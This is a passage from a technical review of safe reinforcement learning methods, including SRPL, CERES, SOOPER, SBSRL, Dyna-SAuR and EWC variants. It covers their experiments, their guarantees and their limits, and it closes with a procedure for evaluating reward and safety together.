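A model of which states are dangerous might also help in a new task. Mani and colleagues trained the steps-to-cost model on PointButton1 and used it on PointGoal1, after changing the sensor readings so that both tasks had the same inputs. When they froze the model and trained a new policy, CPO learned faster and met the threshold sooner than it did without SRPL. Training a new model on PointGoal1 gave a better final return than the frozen one, since the two tasks have different hazards. Continuing to train the old model gave a final return similar to the new model's, and the agent met the threshold sooner.

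The frozen model also worked when the cost threshold d changed on PointGoal1. It predicts the number of steps to an unsafe state, a quantity whose definition does not depend on how many unsafe steps d allows.

### Return against training cost

Any method can earn more reward by taking more risk, so results at one setting may only show that two methods balance reward and safety differently. Mani and colleagues therefore trained agents at several levels of strictness on the robot hand and the four-legged Ant, and plotted each agent's final return against its total training cost. They varied the threshold for CPO and the starting multiplier for conservative safety critics, a method that blocks actions with high predicted risk.

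Stricter settings reduced both failures and return for every method. With SRPL, agents generally earned a higher return for the same training cost, and the benefit grew as the settings became stricter.

With plain CPO, the robot hand stopped moving at a threshold of 0.01, which allows one dropped pen in 100 episodes. Mani and colleagues blame early penalties, but CPO's recovery steps could have the same effect at such a strict threshold, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

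### A test on recorded traffic

In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) tested SRPL in simulations built from two sets of real traffic recordings, Waymo and NuPlan. They trained five algorithms with and without SRPL and evaluated each on 1,000 new scenarios. The cost was 2 for each step in which the car collided or was off the road. P3O is a version of PPO with a penalty for exceeding the cost limit. Each cell shows the result without SRPL, then with it.

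| Algorithm | Waymo success | Waymo cost | NuPlan success | NuPlan cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.88 → 0.82 | 2.00 → 1.52 | 0.79 → 0.78 | 3.26 → 1.33 |
| PPO-Lag | 0.81 → 0.90 | 2.03 → 1.54 | 0.72 → 0.66 | 1.57 → 1.15 |
| PID Lagrangian | 0.67 → 0.92 | 1.15 → 1.22 | 0.52 → 0.71 | 2.49 → 5.17 |
| CRPO | 0.82 → 0.83 | 2.61 → 1.60 | 0.92 → 0.74 | 1.56 → 3.52 |
| P3O | 0.89 → 0.93 | 1.96 → 1.25 | 0.78 → 0.85 | 3.24 → 2.75 |

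Only P3O improved on both measures in both sets. CRPO got worse on both measures in NuPlan, and PID Lagrangian's cost there more than doubled. SRPL made CPO more cautious, the opposite of its effect in the original experiments.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya suggest that CPO's trust region and the added predictions together cause too much caution in complex traffic. Another possible reason is that plain CPO already succeeded in 88 per cent of Waymo scenarios, compared with 9 per cent in Mani and colleagues' driving task, so there was much less caution to remove. Keswani and Bhattacharyya's significance tests compare scenarios, not training runs, and each algorithm had four runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance in training.

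SRPL had a clearer benefit when the sensors were unreliable. Small random errors in the distance readings raised plain CPO's cost from about 2 to over 10, while CPO with SRPL stayed below 3 at every noise level tested.

### Dangers that steps cannot measure

Mani and colleagues acknowledge that SRPL can miss a danger that is many steps away. In their example, an agent enters a long single track that ends in an unsafe state. The agent can no longer avoid the danger, but the model rates its state as safe because the end is so far away. The cost critic may not help much either, because with γ = 0.99 it discounts a cost of 1 that is 200 steps ahead to 0.13.

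SRPL's labels also don't reflect how serious a failure is. A state five steps before a scratched bumper gets the same label as one five steps before a collision with a pedestrian. A designer could train a separate model for each kind of harm, but this would make the input larger and leave fewer examples for each model.

### Checking actions only near danger

Information about risky states can also limit where a safety filter operates. *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Doan, Le and Ta, 2025) starts from a filter that scores actions using experience from related tasks. When an action scores below the average for its state, the filter replaces it 95 per cent of the time. Nearly every state has some below-average action, so the filter interferes even where every action is safe. In three grids with lava to cross, the agent with this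 filter stayed near the start and earned no reward.

Doan and colleagues added a check on the state:

1. Before the main training, they train a network to turn pictures of the grid into short lists of numbers. Safe states end up far from states in which one move could lead into lava.
2. During training, the agent stores up to 100 of these lists for states in which it made a dangerous move.
3. At each step, it compares the current state with ten stored ones. It uses the action filter only if the average distance is below a fixed limit.

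The agent could now reach the goal, and had the highest return on two of the three grids. It entered the lava more often than the agent with the constant filter, but much less often than agents with no filter. The evidence is limited to three training runs per grid, and the results varied widely on two of the grids.

The average distance works as a test only because the first network has learned to group dangerous states together. MICE's random projection does not group them this way, so a state could exactly match one stored dangerous state and still be far from the average. MICE avoids this problem by using only the nearest neighbours.

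### Learning which actions to exclude

The earlier paper *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* (Pham, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018) presented CERES, which uses past experience to rule out dangerous actions. It trains a network to limit the actions allowed in each state. If the policy proposes an action outside these limits, CERES uses the closest action within them.

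The network needs examples of good and bad actions, but an episode that ends in a crash doesn't show which action made the crash unavoidable. CERES sorts the actions as follows:

1. It labels the last action before a crash as bad. It labels an action as good if the agent survived for more than a set number of steps afterwards.
2. For the uncertain actions in between, it returns the simulator to the state that followed the action. A second policy, which earns reward only for surviving, tries to recover from there.
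3. If this policy survives for the set number of steps, CERES labels the action and all earlier ones in the episode as good.
4. If it fails in several attempts, CERES labels the action and all later ones as bad.

Suppose a car accelerates towards a wall for ten steps and could still have braked in time after the sixth. CERES labels the first six actions as good and the last four as bad. Intrinsic fear with a radius of ten would treat all the states on the way to the wall as dangerous and could teach the agent to avoid stretches of road where it could still stop.

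Pham and colleagues first tested the learned limits in a fixed maze, deriving 7,228 good actions and 15,994 bad ones from 500 routes steered by a person. The agent with learned limits earned more than ordinary PPO from the start and finished with a higher reward. In mazes with random obstacles, CERES collected its own examples. It helped most when the policy received only the agent's position and the target, while the network that set the limits received the obstacle information.

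CERES has to return to states just before a crash and try to escape, often several times. This is easy in a simulator, but on a real machine the attempts could cause the accidents the method is meant to prevent.

A wrongly excluded action is also hard to restore, because the agent no longer tries it and gets no evidence that it is safe. CERES reduces this problem early in training by applying the limits only some of the time, and more often as they become better at separating good actions from bad. The algorithm in *Learn What Not to Learn* (2018) instead predicts how strongly the evidence favours excluding an action, subtracts a margin for uncertainty, and excludes the action only if the result reaches a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, a prediction of 0.8 excludes the action if the margin is 0.1 but not if it is 0.5. The agent can therefore keep trying an action after one or two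 bad experiences.

Excluding actions can be too cautious under an average cost limit, even when those actions are correctly identified as unsafe, because it would keep the delivery agent out of the yard no matter how high the limit d is. SRPL leaves the choice of whether to enter to the policy. Excluding actions makes more sense when d is zero or the harm is irreversible, since no later reward can justify the risk in those cases.

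## Exploring when violations during training are unacceptable

Most of the methods so far learn about danger from unsafe steps the agent has already taken. If one collision could wreck the machine or injure someone, the agent needs another source of knowledge before it starts. This can be a policy that is already safe, or a model of the environment where the agent can make mistakes without harm.

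### A critic that overestimates danger

An earlier approach still learns from failures but tries to have fewer of them. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trains a safety critic to overestimate the probability that an action leads to failure. A failure costs 1 and ends the episode, so J_C is the probability of failure and the threshold d is the highest probability the designer accepts.

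The critic learns from a replay buffer. Each update also raises the danger it predicts for actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the buffer. The two changes roughly cancel for actions common in both. For actions the policy favours but the agent has rarely tried, the increase dominates, so they look dangerous until there is evidence about them.

Before each step, the policy proposes up to 100 actions, and the agent takes one whose estimated failure probability is within

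limit = (1 − γ)(d − failure rate in the previous round)

If no proposal passes, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimate. With γ = 0.99, d = 0.03 and a previous failure rate of 0.01, the limit is 0.0002. If the previous rate was above 0.03, the limit is negative, which no probability can meet, so the agent takes the safest proposal at every step.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, each policy update satisfies

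J_C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

This is CPO's bound with two extra terms. ζ is the error from estimating the failure rate on a limited sample, and Δ is the critic's average overestimate of the cost advantage. The last term is the same as in CPO's bound and, with typical settings, just as loose.

The experiments used five simulated tasks, including pushing an upright block without toppling it and walking on four legs without falling. At a threshold of d = 0.03, the method had up to 50 per cent fewer failures than earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or higher reward. Agents still failed at d = 0 because the critic was inaccurate early in training. Agents also learned the task more slowly under a stricter threshold. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with only a failure signal has to fail a few times.

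Mani and colleagues later ran the method for two million steps on PointGoal1 and PointButton1. It satisfied the constraint better than another off-policy algorithm but earned less reward, and adding SRPL's predictions of nearby danger made it learn faster. The difference between the two sets of results may come from the tasks. When a failure ends the episode, a risky action seldom increases the total reward. In Safety Gym, the episode continues after an unsafe step, and Mani and colleagues' threshold of 10 allows several such steps, so an agent that rejects every risky action gives up reward it could have earned without exceeding the threshold.

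### Starting from a policy that is already safe

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a policy that already meets the threshold, called the prior policy. This policy can come from a simulator or from recorded data, and it may be slow or clumsy. The paper's algorithm, SOOPER, also trains several neural networks to predict the next state and treats the model as uncertain where the networks disagree.

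In the real environment, each step works as follows:

1. The algorithm adds up the cost of the episode so far.
2. The new policy proposes an action. The algorithm estimates the cost of taking it and then following the prior policy for the rest of the episode. It adds a penalty for model uncertainty, so that the estimate errs on the high side.
3. If the cost so far plus the estimate is below d, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the prior policy chooses the action.

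Suppose the cost budget d is 25 and a car has incurred a cost of 12 so far. (The real algorithm discounts these costs.) For the next action, the model predicts a further cost of 5, and the uncertainty penalty adds 4. The total is 21, so the car takes the action. A moment later, the cost so far is 14 and the estimate for the next action is 12. The total of 26 exceeds the budget, so the prior policy takes over. The new policy doesn't have to be safe by itself, as long as the prior policy can still finish the episode within the budget.

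The new policy trains in the learned model, where it can try risky behaviour without real consequences. A simulated episode ends when the prior policy would have to take over, and the agent then receives a low estimate of what the prior policy would earn from there. If the estimate is 4 and a safe continuation would earn 7, the agent learns to avoid the handover. When Wendl and colleagues removed these early endings, the agent still incurred high costs in two tasks, because nothing in its training showed when the prior policy would take over.

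### Why the set of safe policies has to grow

At first, the only policies known to be safe are those whose cost stays within d under every model that fits the agent's data. The best policy may not be among them, even if it is actually safe. Suppose the quickest way to a goal leads through a gap between obstacles. The model predicts a cost of 10 and the uncertainty penalty adds 20, so the total of 30 exceeds the limit of d = 25. An agent that seeks reward only among policies known to be safe avoids the gap, so it gathers no data there and the penalty stays at 20.

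Deliberate expansion gives the agent a reason to gather that data. Driving near the gap, at a safe distance, earns no extra reward, but it lets the agent learn how the car steers in tight spaces. If this halves the penalty, the pessimistic cost falls to 20 and the agent may use the gap.

Earlier methods expanded the safe set in a separate phase that ignored reward, so the agent could perform very badly until the phase ended. SOOPER instead adds a bonus for model uncertainty to the reward in its simulated training. In a cart-pole swing-up task, a small bonus left the safe set too small, a large one made the agent explore too much, and an intermediate one worked best.

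Wendl and colleagues prove that the average shortfall from the best feasible return shrinks towards zero as training continues. Their proof relies on the prior policy interfering less with the best policy as the model improves. This would not happen for the delivery agent at d = 25. Like Sauté RL, SOOPER can't offset high-cost episodes with zero-cost ones, so even with a perfect model the prior policy would keep the agent out of the yard.

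### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

In five simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained the prior policy under altered physics and then let SOOPER continue training under the true physics. SOOPER's average cost stayed within the threshold throughout training in every task. No other method that met the threshold achieved clearly higher reward than SOOPER. Each measurement was an average over 128 episodes, so individual episodes may have exceeded the threshold.

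They also trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. The prior policy came from a simulator. Over five training runs, SOOPER roughly doubled its reward and kept the measured cost within the threshold throughout.

A prior policy that can do some of the task is more useful than one that only avoids harm. In a version of PointGoal1 with a smaller goal, Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with a method that braked whenever an action looked unsafe. Braking also satisfied the constraint, but the agent learned more slowly than with SOOPER. Agents that used a safe fallback but learned the task from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes.

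### Checking a policy in several possible worlds

SOOPER's penalty can be larger than necessary because it increases with all uncertainty, including uncertainty that doesn't affect safety. Suppose one network predicts that a car will drift slightly left and another predicts slightly right, and the road is wide enough for both. Neither predicts a collision, but their disagreement still raises the estimated cost.

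Vignola and colleagues avoid this in Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning (SBSRL), published in May 2026. The algorithm draws several complete models consistent with what the designer knows, and accepts a policy only if its expected cost is below d, minus a small margin, in every model. On the wide road, both models give a low cost, so the policy passes.

SBSRL also replaces the exploration bonus with a requirement that each policy visit states uncertain enough for the agent to learn something. If the most rewarding policy already does so, the requirement changes nothing. Once no safe policy can meet it, exploration stops and the agent maximises reward.

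In tests on a pendulum and a pole mounted on a cart, SBSRL with 30 sampled models stayed within the threshold in every episode and reached nearly the best return. A version that checked only the average model violated the constraint in both tasks, which shows that sampling helped prevent violations.

For larger tasks, Vignola and colleagues used five neural networks. They trained a race car for 75 episodes with a cost threshold of d = 15, where the cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions. The car first learned a policy from 25,000 recorded transitions, then improved it without exceeding the threshold in any of three training runs. In five simulated tasks, SBSRL also stayed safe and achieved higher reward than SOOPER from the same starting data. The teams behind the two methods overlap, so the comparison is not independent, but it fits the argument that SOOPER's penalty is too broad.

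### Learning a safety filter from recorded data

In April 2026, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, presented Dyna-SAuR, which does not require a safe starting policy. It needs recorded data and a definition of failure, such as a pole tilting too far. It then repeats four steps:

1. It trains a model on all the data and marks the states and actions for which the model's predictions are certain enough.
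2. Inside the model, it trains a safety filter. The filter earns 1 for each step that is both safe and certain. With γ = 0.99, it loses 100 and the simulated episode ends if it enters a failed or uncertain state.
3. It trains a control policy in the model and the real environment. When the policy proposes an action that the filter excludes, the agent takes the closest allowed action instead.
4. It adds the new data to the old. The certain region grows, so the next filter can allow more.

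The filter could satisfy step 2 by excluding almost everything, so training also penalizes it for being restrictive. Without that penalty, the filter still prevented failures on the cart task, but the agent received less reward. Dyna-SAuR trains both the filter and the control policy from scratch in every round, partly to avoid the primacy bias that Nikishin and colleagues described.

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on a cart that must carry an upright pole close to the end of its track, and on a two-legged walking robot. Each result averages ten training runs. Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer training failures than PPO-Lag and two other methods, with at most one failure per run on the cart task. Its return was the highest of the safe methods on the cart task and about equal to PPO-Lag's on the walker. A method with no safety mechanism had a higher return on both tasks.

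These failure counts exclude the initial data collection, which took 30,000 steps for the cart and four million for the walker, or at least 8,000 walker episodes of at most 500 steps each. A stabilising controller supplied the actions during this phase, but the researchers added noise and replaced every second action with a random one, without any safety constraint. They gave PPO-Lag and the other safe method the same number of uncounted steps, so the comparison is reasonable. But on a real robot, a designer would have to count any falls during those four million steps.

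The certain region grew far beyond the initial data on the cart task, but return stopped improving on the walker. Dyna-SAuR has no equivalent of SOOPER's bonus or SBSRL's minimum. Eisele and colleagues see slow expansion in complex tasks as a limitation and suggest adding deliberate exploration.

### What the guarantees cover

| Method | Needed before training | What the safety claim covers | Support |
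|---|---|---|---|
| SOOPER | A safe policy and a calibrated model | Expected cost in every training episode | Proof and experiments |
| SBSRL | A calibrated model and at least one policy that is safe under it | Expected cost in every training episode | Proof for Gaussian processes, experiments for neural networks |
| Dyna-SAuR | Recorded data and a definition of failure | Every step over a limited horizon | Experiments only |

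A model is calibrated if its uncertainty range is wide enough to include the true value. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives such a range for each prediction, but it becomes too slow with large amounts of data.

The proofs for SOOPER and SBSRL limit only the expected cost, so an unlucky episode can still exceed d. Neither method works as intended at d = 0, because a total cost cannot be below zero. SOOPER lets the new policy act only when the estimated total is below d, so the prior policy would stay in control forever. SBSRL assumes a starting policy whose cost is below d by some margin, which would be impossible. On the race car, d = 15 allowed light contact with the tyres. Dyna-SAuR is closer to what a designer needs when a single unsafe step is unacceptable, but it has no proof that its filter works outside the model.

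SBSRL's proof also requires far more models than the experiments used, because at least one must be close to the true system. For a system with four state variables, suppose B, the bound on how far the true system differs from the starting model, is 2, and the term for how close a sample must come is 1. A guarantee with 95 per cent confidence then requires nearly 490,000 models. Vignola and colleagues used 30 or five and observed that this was enough. Their main Gaussian process experiments also used a faster sampling method that the proof does not cover, although the method it does cover performed about equally well and had no violations.

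### When the assumptions are realistic

A safe starting policy is realistic for a machine that already runs under a conventional controller or has a good simulator. It is harder to find for a new kind of robot, especially one that cannot safely stop, such as a drone in flight.

SOOPER requires that the prior policy's expected cost from every state be no higher than the best policy's, so a prior policy that is safe only from the usual starting positions is not enough. For example, a cautious driving policy that has never gone above walking pace may not be able to recover when the new policy hands over control at full speed. The designer should therefore train and test the prior policy from fast and awkward states as well. *RECREG* (2026) narrows this problem by learning the backup policy alongside the main one, but its safety theorem still assumes that every starting state is safe under the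 backup policy.

Calibration is hard to check for dangers missing from the data. If a race car has only driven on a dry track, all its networks may predict normal grip on a wet patch. Because they agree, the uncertainty looks small even though the predictions are wrong. Eisele and colleagues tested their model on a grid of cart states and found only small errors inside the certain region, which is good evidence for that task. Such a test is easy in a simulator, but on a real machine it would mean trying the dangerous states.

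### When the pessimistic estimate is too wide

An overly pessimistic estimate keeps the agent close to its starting behaviour. With SOOPER, the prior policy takes over at almost every step, so the agent earns little more reward than it did before training. With Dyna-SAuR, the filter can exclude the whole area around the goal.

The penalty weight in SOOPER's proof would have this effect in many tasks. With γ = 0.99, a maximum cost of 1 per step, four state variables, a noise level of 0.1 and a confidence factor of 2, the weight is 5,940. A model uncertainty of 0.001 at every step then adds 594 to the discounted cost estimate, compared with a discounted equivalent of about 2.5 for the usual threshold. The designer therefore has to choose a much smaller weight, which weakens the link between the proof and the trained agent.

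Moderate pessimism is much less harmful. On the pole swing-up task, when Wendl and colleagues raised the pessimism weight, the agent met the constraint more reliably and lost only a little reward. On the cart task, using more networks in SBSRL similarly increased the safety margin and slightly lowered the return.

More data can correct an estimate that is too wide, if the agent can collect it safely. But SBSRL's optimality proof covers only policies that the agent can reach from its starting policy through a series of small, safe changes. If a car can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and every policy in between hits it, an agent that starts on the left may never find a faster route on the right. The designer could supply a second safe policy that passes on the right.

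To detect excessive pessimism, a designer can record how often the prior policy or filter overrides the agent, and compare predicted costs with measured ones. In SOOPER's experiments, overrides became less frequent during training. If overrides stay frequent while measured costs remain far below predictions, the designer can reduce the penalty in small steps, and should do so in a simulator first.

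## Keeping safety constraints in memory when the task changes

The methods so far assume the environment works the same way throughout training. A real robot may lose a leg or be given a new task, and it can then break a safety rule it used to follow, even though the rule hasn't changed. Continual reinforcement learning studies agents that learn a series of tasks and need to remember the earlier ones.

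### Why learned caution disappears

A robot's policy network uses experience with one body and one task to learn which joint forces keep the robot under a speed limit. If the robot loses a leg, the same forces produce different speeds, and the cost critic still predicts costs for the old body. Training on the damaged body then changes weights that the old safe behaviour depended on, so the robot may be unsafe again after its repair.

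A rise in cost counts as forgetting only when the robot is returning to a task that it had learned to do safely. On a first attempt, the robot has no safe behaviour for that task to remember. The mechanism is the same as for forgetting within one task, but a task change cuts off the old data all at once.

The parking experiment in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* shows how fast an agent can lose a skill when the task changes. Agents trained to park a simulated car in four kinds of space, one after another, for 500,000 steps each. PPO, which has no replay buffer, lost most of its skill at the first task, perpendicular parking, soon after the second began. Soft actor-critic had a replay buffer of a million transitions and kept the skill until about step 1.25 million, when newer data had replaced half of its perpendicular parking data.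 When the task changed at random from episode to episode, the agents learned all four tasks about as well as agents trained on a single task. The networks therefore had enough capacity for all four, and the order of training caused the forgetting.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which needs no old data during later training:

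1. At the end of task A, the algorithm saves the network's weights, θ*.
2. It estimates the importance Fᵢ of each weight, known as its Fisher information. For a policy network, this is the average squared gradient of the log probability of the actions taken, which measures how strongly a small change in the weight would affect those actions.
3. While training on task B, it minimises

loss on task B + Σ (μ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

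Here μ sets how strongly the algorithm protects the old task. (Papers usually call it λ, but it is not the Lagrange multiplier.) With μ = 10, moving a weight by 0.5 adds 5 to the loss if its importance is 4, but only 0.0125 if its importance is 0.01. The network can therefore learn the new task mainly by changing weights that mattered little for the old one.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that is stiffer for important weights. When they penalized changes to all weights equally in an image recognition test, the network remembered the first task better but couldn't learn the second properly. They also trained DQN agents on sets of ten Atari games. Without EWC, an agent never learned to play more than one game at a time, while agents with EWC learned several. These agents also had separate replay buffers and a few separate network parameters for each game, so EWC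 was not their only protection against forgetting.

EWC helped PPO much less in the parking experiment. Success on the earlier tasks fell by an average of 90 percentage points without EWC and by 76 with the best EWC setting tested.

The importance values measure how much each weight affects the policy's actions and don't account for cost, so EWC preserves whatever the old policy did, including speeding.

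### Damaged robots and a coffee mug

Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025), in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control*, tested this with HalfCheetah and Ant, two of the speed-limited running robots from Safety-Gymnasium. Every million steps, they removed the robot's front or back legs or restored its full body. They chose such drastic damage because a single policy could cope with milder changes, such as different mass or friction.

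CPO kept HalfCheetah's cost low, but its return on the undamaged body fell by an average of 47 per cent from one visit to the next. Under PPO with EWC, return fell by only 26 per cent, but cost was about 32 times as high as under CPO.

In April 2026 the team published a larger study, *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, with more algorithms and a third benchmark, Safe Continual World. In this benchmark, a robot arm learns to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer, with two million steps for each task, and then repeats the sequence. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its target. The cost of each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, up to 90 when it lies flat.

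CPO's cost spiked when the arm first switched from the tap to the button. The arm had never tried to reach the button past a mug, so this spike doesn't prove forgetting. But the cost spiked again when the arm returned to the button task, which it had already practiced for two million steps, and this is better evidence of forgetting.

### Safe EWC and Cost-Fisher EWC

The team tested two ways of bringing cost into PPO with EWC. The first, Safe EWC, replaces the reward with

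r − 5C

where C is the cost of the step. EWC then protects the weights of a policy that has learned to avoid cost. This amounts to Lagrangian training with the multiplier fixed at 5 and no threshold d. With a multiplier that high, the delivery agent would always take the long route.

The researchers also tried adding five times the cost to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. The results match those of PPO with EWC to the last digit, so the added term probably had no effect. A recorded cost is a fixed number and has no gradient with respect to the network's weights. The researchers suggest instead that the term was too weak to compete with the others in the loss.

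The second variant, Cost-Fisher EWC, changes the importance values instead of the reward. It multiplies each sample's contribution to Fᵢ by 1/(c + 1), where c is the sample's cost. A step with no cost counts in full, a step above the speed limit (cost 1) counts half, and a step with the mug lying flat (cost 90) counts 1/91. This should hold the weights that produce low-cost behaviour in place while leaving those that produce costly behaviour free to change.

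### The trade-off between safety, memory and success

The next table gives averages over five training runs and all tasks in each benchmark. Forgetting is the drop in return or success between the end of one visit to a task and the start of the next visit, divided by the range of performance.

| Algorithm | HalfCheetah return | Forgetting | Total cost | Arm success | Forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
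| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 | 0.89 | 0.440 | 112,210 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 | 0.85 | 0.560 | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 | 0.12 | 0.025 | 55,758 |
| PID Lagrangian | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 | 0.01 | −0.618 | 18,057 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 | 0.88 | 0.366 | 130,253 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 | 0.14 | 0.070 | 25,014 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 | 0.79 | 0.510 | 126,259 |

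On HalfCheetah, Safe EWC forgot much less than CPO, with a slightly higher return and a lower cost. The cost difference is uncertain, because Safe EWC's average of 393 has a standard deviation of 452. The difference is clearer on Ant, where Safe EWC's cost was 312 (standard deviation 66) and CPO's was 886 (standard deviation 86), with almost equal returns.

On the arm, Safe EWC cut the cost by nearly two thirds compared with CPO, but success fell from 0.85 to 0.14. Cost-Fisher EWC kept success at 0.79 but had a higher average cost than plain PPO. The standard deviations are again very large, at about 92,000 for CPO and 252,000 for Cost-Fisher EWC.

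Cost-Fisher EWC probably failed because its PPO agent was trained only to maximise reward. The agent had learned little safe behaviour for EWC to protect, and weaker protection for costly behaviour doesn't stop the agent from learning it again. The same importance values might work better with an algorithm that enforces a constraint.

Having a constraint does not seem to explain CPO's forgetting, because PPO-Lag and PID Lagrangian also enforce one and forgot about as little as plain PPO on HalfCheetah. CPO had a higher learning rate than the PPO methods and converged faster, so it had more to forget each time the task changed. It is also unclear how much EWC helps, since adding it to PPO left forgetting on HalfCheetah at 0.242.

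The results for single tasks are less favourable to Safe EWC. With HalfCheetah's front leg missing, its cost was 359 and CPO's was 39, but in the 2025 experiments Safe EWC's was 17 and CPO's was 630. On the arm, Safe EWC almost never closed the tap or the drawer, and its low overall cost came from those two tasks, where an arm that doesn't reach past the mug is unlikely to tip it. Safe EWC succeeded 39 per cent of the time with the button, but its cost on that task was about 42,000, five times CPO's.

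Part of the arm's excessive caution may come from the scale of the cost. Coursey and colleagues chose the factor of 5 for the running robots by dividing the highest reward that PPO with EWC reached by its highest cost. With this factor, a running robot loses 5 reward for an unsafe step, but the arm loses 450 for each step with the mug lying flat.

The threshold for the constrained methods has a similar problem. The researchers kept d at 25 for the arm because they considered a 25-degree tilt acceptable. If d limits the total over a 500-step episode, as it does for the running robots, a single step at that tilt reaches the limit. This could explain why PPO-Lag and PID Lagrangian rarely completed the arm tasks either.

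### What the forgetting score misses

The study measures forgetting by return or success, so it can miss the loss of a safety constraint. Suppose a robot leaves a task with a return of 2,000 and a cost of 20, and comes back with a return of 2,600 and a cost of 400. It has forgotten the speed limit, but the forgetting score would show an improvement. An agent also can't forget a task it never learned, so the low forgetting scores of PPO-Lag, PID Lagrangian and Safe EWC on the arm are weak evidence that these methods prevent forgetting.

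The total costs can be used to rank the methods, but not to tell which stayed within d. PPO's final return of 3,892 on the undamaged HalfCheetah requires an average speed of at least 3.9 metres per second if an episode lasts the usual 1,000 steps. The speed limit is 3.21, so by the end PPO must have exceeded it for much of each episode. Yet its reported cost for a visit of a million steps is only about 20,000, so the totals probably add up periodic averages instead of the cost of every step.

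The algorithms were also told when each task changed. EWC needs this information because it saves the weights and calculates their importance at each change. A missing leg may be easy to detect, but gradual wear has no clear starting point. In the Atari experiments, Kirkpatrick and colleagues had their agent infer which game it was playing, and telling it the game improved its score only modestly. But Atari games look very different from one another, and a worn joint may look the same as a new one.

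### Combining EWC with a constrained algorithm

*Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Josifovski, Gu and colleagues, 2025) adds EWC to an algorithm that already enforces a cost limit. Like CRPO, the algorithm switches between reducing cost and raising reward, but near the limit it combines the two updates and removes the parts that conflict.

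They first trained a robot arm in simulation to reach four targets without hitting its joint limits, while randomly varying the physics. They then calculated how important each weight was and continued training on a real arm, one target at a time, with a limit ten times stricter. They trained on each target for only 100 episodes.

Agents that optimised only reward in this second stage learned to move faster, overshot the targets and hit the joint limits, with or without EWC. Agents that also reduced cost stayed safer, but without EWC they adapted quickly to the current target and did worse on the others. Only agents that combined cost reduction with EWC improved overall performance across all four targets compared with the original policy. They adapted more slowly, and they were safer partly because they slowed down near a target or did not approach it.

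Unlike the benchmark study, this experiment measured cost on targets that the agent was not practising at the time. In a second test, the real arm had to grasp a box. Its success rate rose from 20 to 60 per cent over five training runs, and there were no collisions after adaptation.

### Limiting how far the weights can move

A large enough reward on the new task can outweigh EWC's penalty. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, replace the penalty with fixed limits:

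1. An engineer supplies a rule that labels unsafe actions, such as moving towards an adjacent hole. The algorithm lists every state that has an unsafe action, along with the safe actions available there.
2. It calculates a range for each weight around its current value. For any combination of weights within these ranges, the policy's most probable action is provably safe in every listed state.
3. It trains on the new task with PPO and moves any weight that leaves its range back to the edge.

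The proof uses the total probability of the safe actions. If three of four actions are safe and their total probability exceeds 0.75, at least one of them has a probability above 0.25. The unsafe action then has a probability below 0.25, so the most probable action must be safe.

Anisimov and colleagues trained agents on a small frozen lake with holes in the ice, then on a second layout with the holes in different places. Agents learned to reach the goal in the second layout with every method. When they were tested again on the first layout, 10 per cent of episodes were safe with ordinary PPO training, 60 per cent with EWC and 100 per cent with SafeAdapt. The experiment measures the loss of safety directly and shows that EWC can fail even when the original policy was completely safe.

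The guarantee requires a finite list of states and covers only the old task, so the agent can still fall through the ice while learning the new one. It also assumes the agent always takes its most probable action, which rules out random exploration on the old task. Like other methods that exclude unsafe actions, this one is too strict when the threshold d is positive.

### When the limits themselves should change

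Sometimes the old limits are no longer right. A following distance that is safe in light traffic may be too short in heavy traffic, although the goal of avoiding collisions stays the same. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) presents LILAC+, which predicts how traffic will change and adjusts the limits in advance. It tightens them further if the predicted change is faster than any from which the agent has recently recovered.

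In a simulated motorway merging task, LILAC+ reduced the average number of violations from 4.76 with fixed limits to 1.55, while reward fell from 119 to 110. An agent with no limits had 165 violations and a reward of 178. LILAC+ read the current traffic conditions directly from the simulator. A real car would have to estimate them from its sensors, and a wrong estimate could leave the limits too loose just as the traffic became more dangerous.

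## Measuring safety and reward together

An agent can raise its return by breaking the cost limit, and it can lower its cost by doing very little, so neither return nor cost means much alone. An average cost can also hide disastrous episodes, and an agent whose final policy is safe may have done a lot of harm during training.

### An evaluation procedure

1. Fix the cost threshold d, the length of training and the rule for choosing the final policy in advance. Tune every method with the same effort.
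2. Train each method at least five times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's chance events.
3. Freeze each final policy and run it for 100 or more episodes in layouts it did not train on. Let it choose actions as it will in use.
4. Record the average return and cost. Use only the environment's own reward and cost, without any bonus or intrinsic cost that the method adds.
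5. Record the share of episodes that cost more than d, and by how much they exceed it.
6. Record the training cost, both in total and above d.
7. Run the same tests on an agent that ignores cost and on one that stands still.
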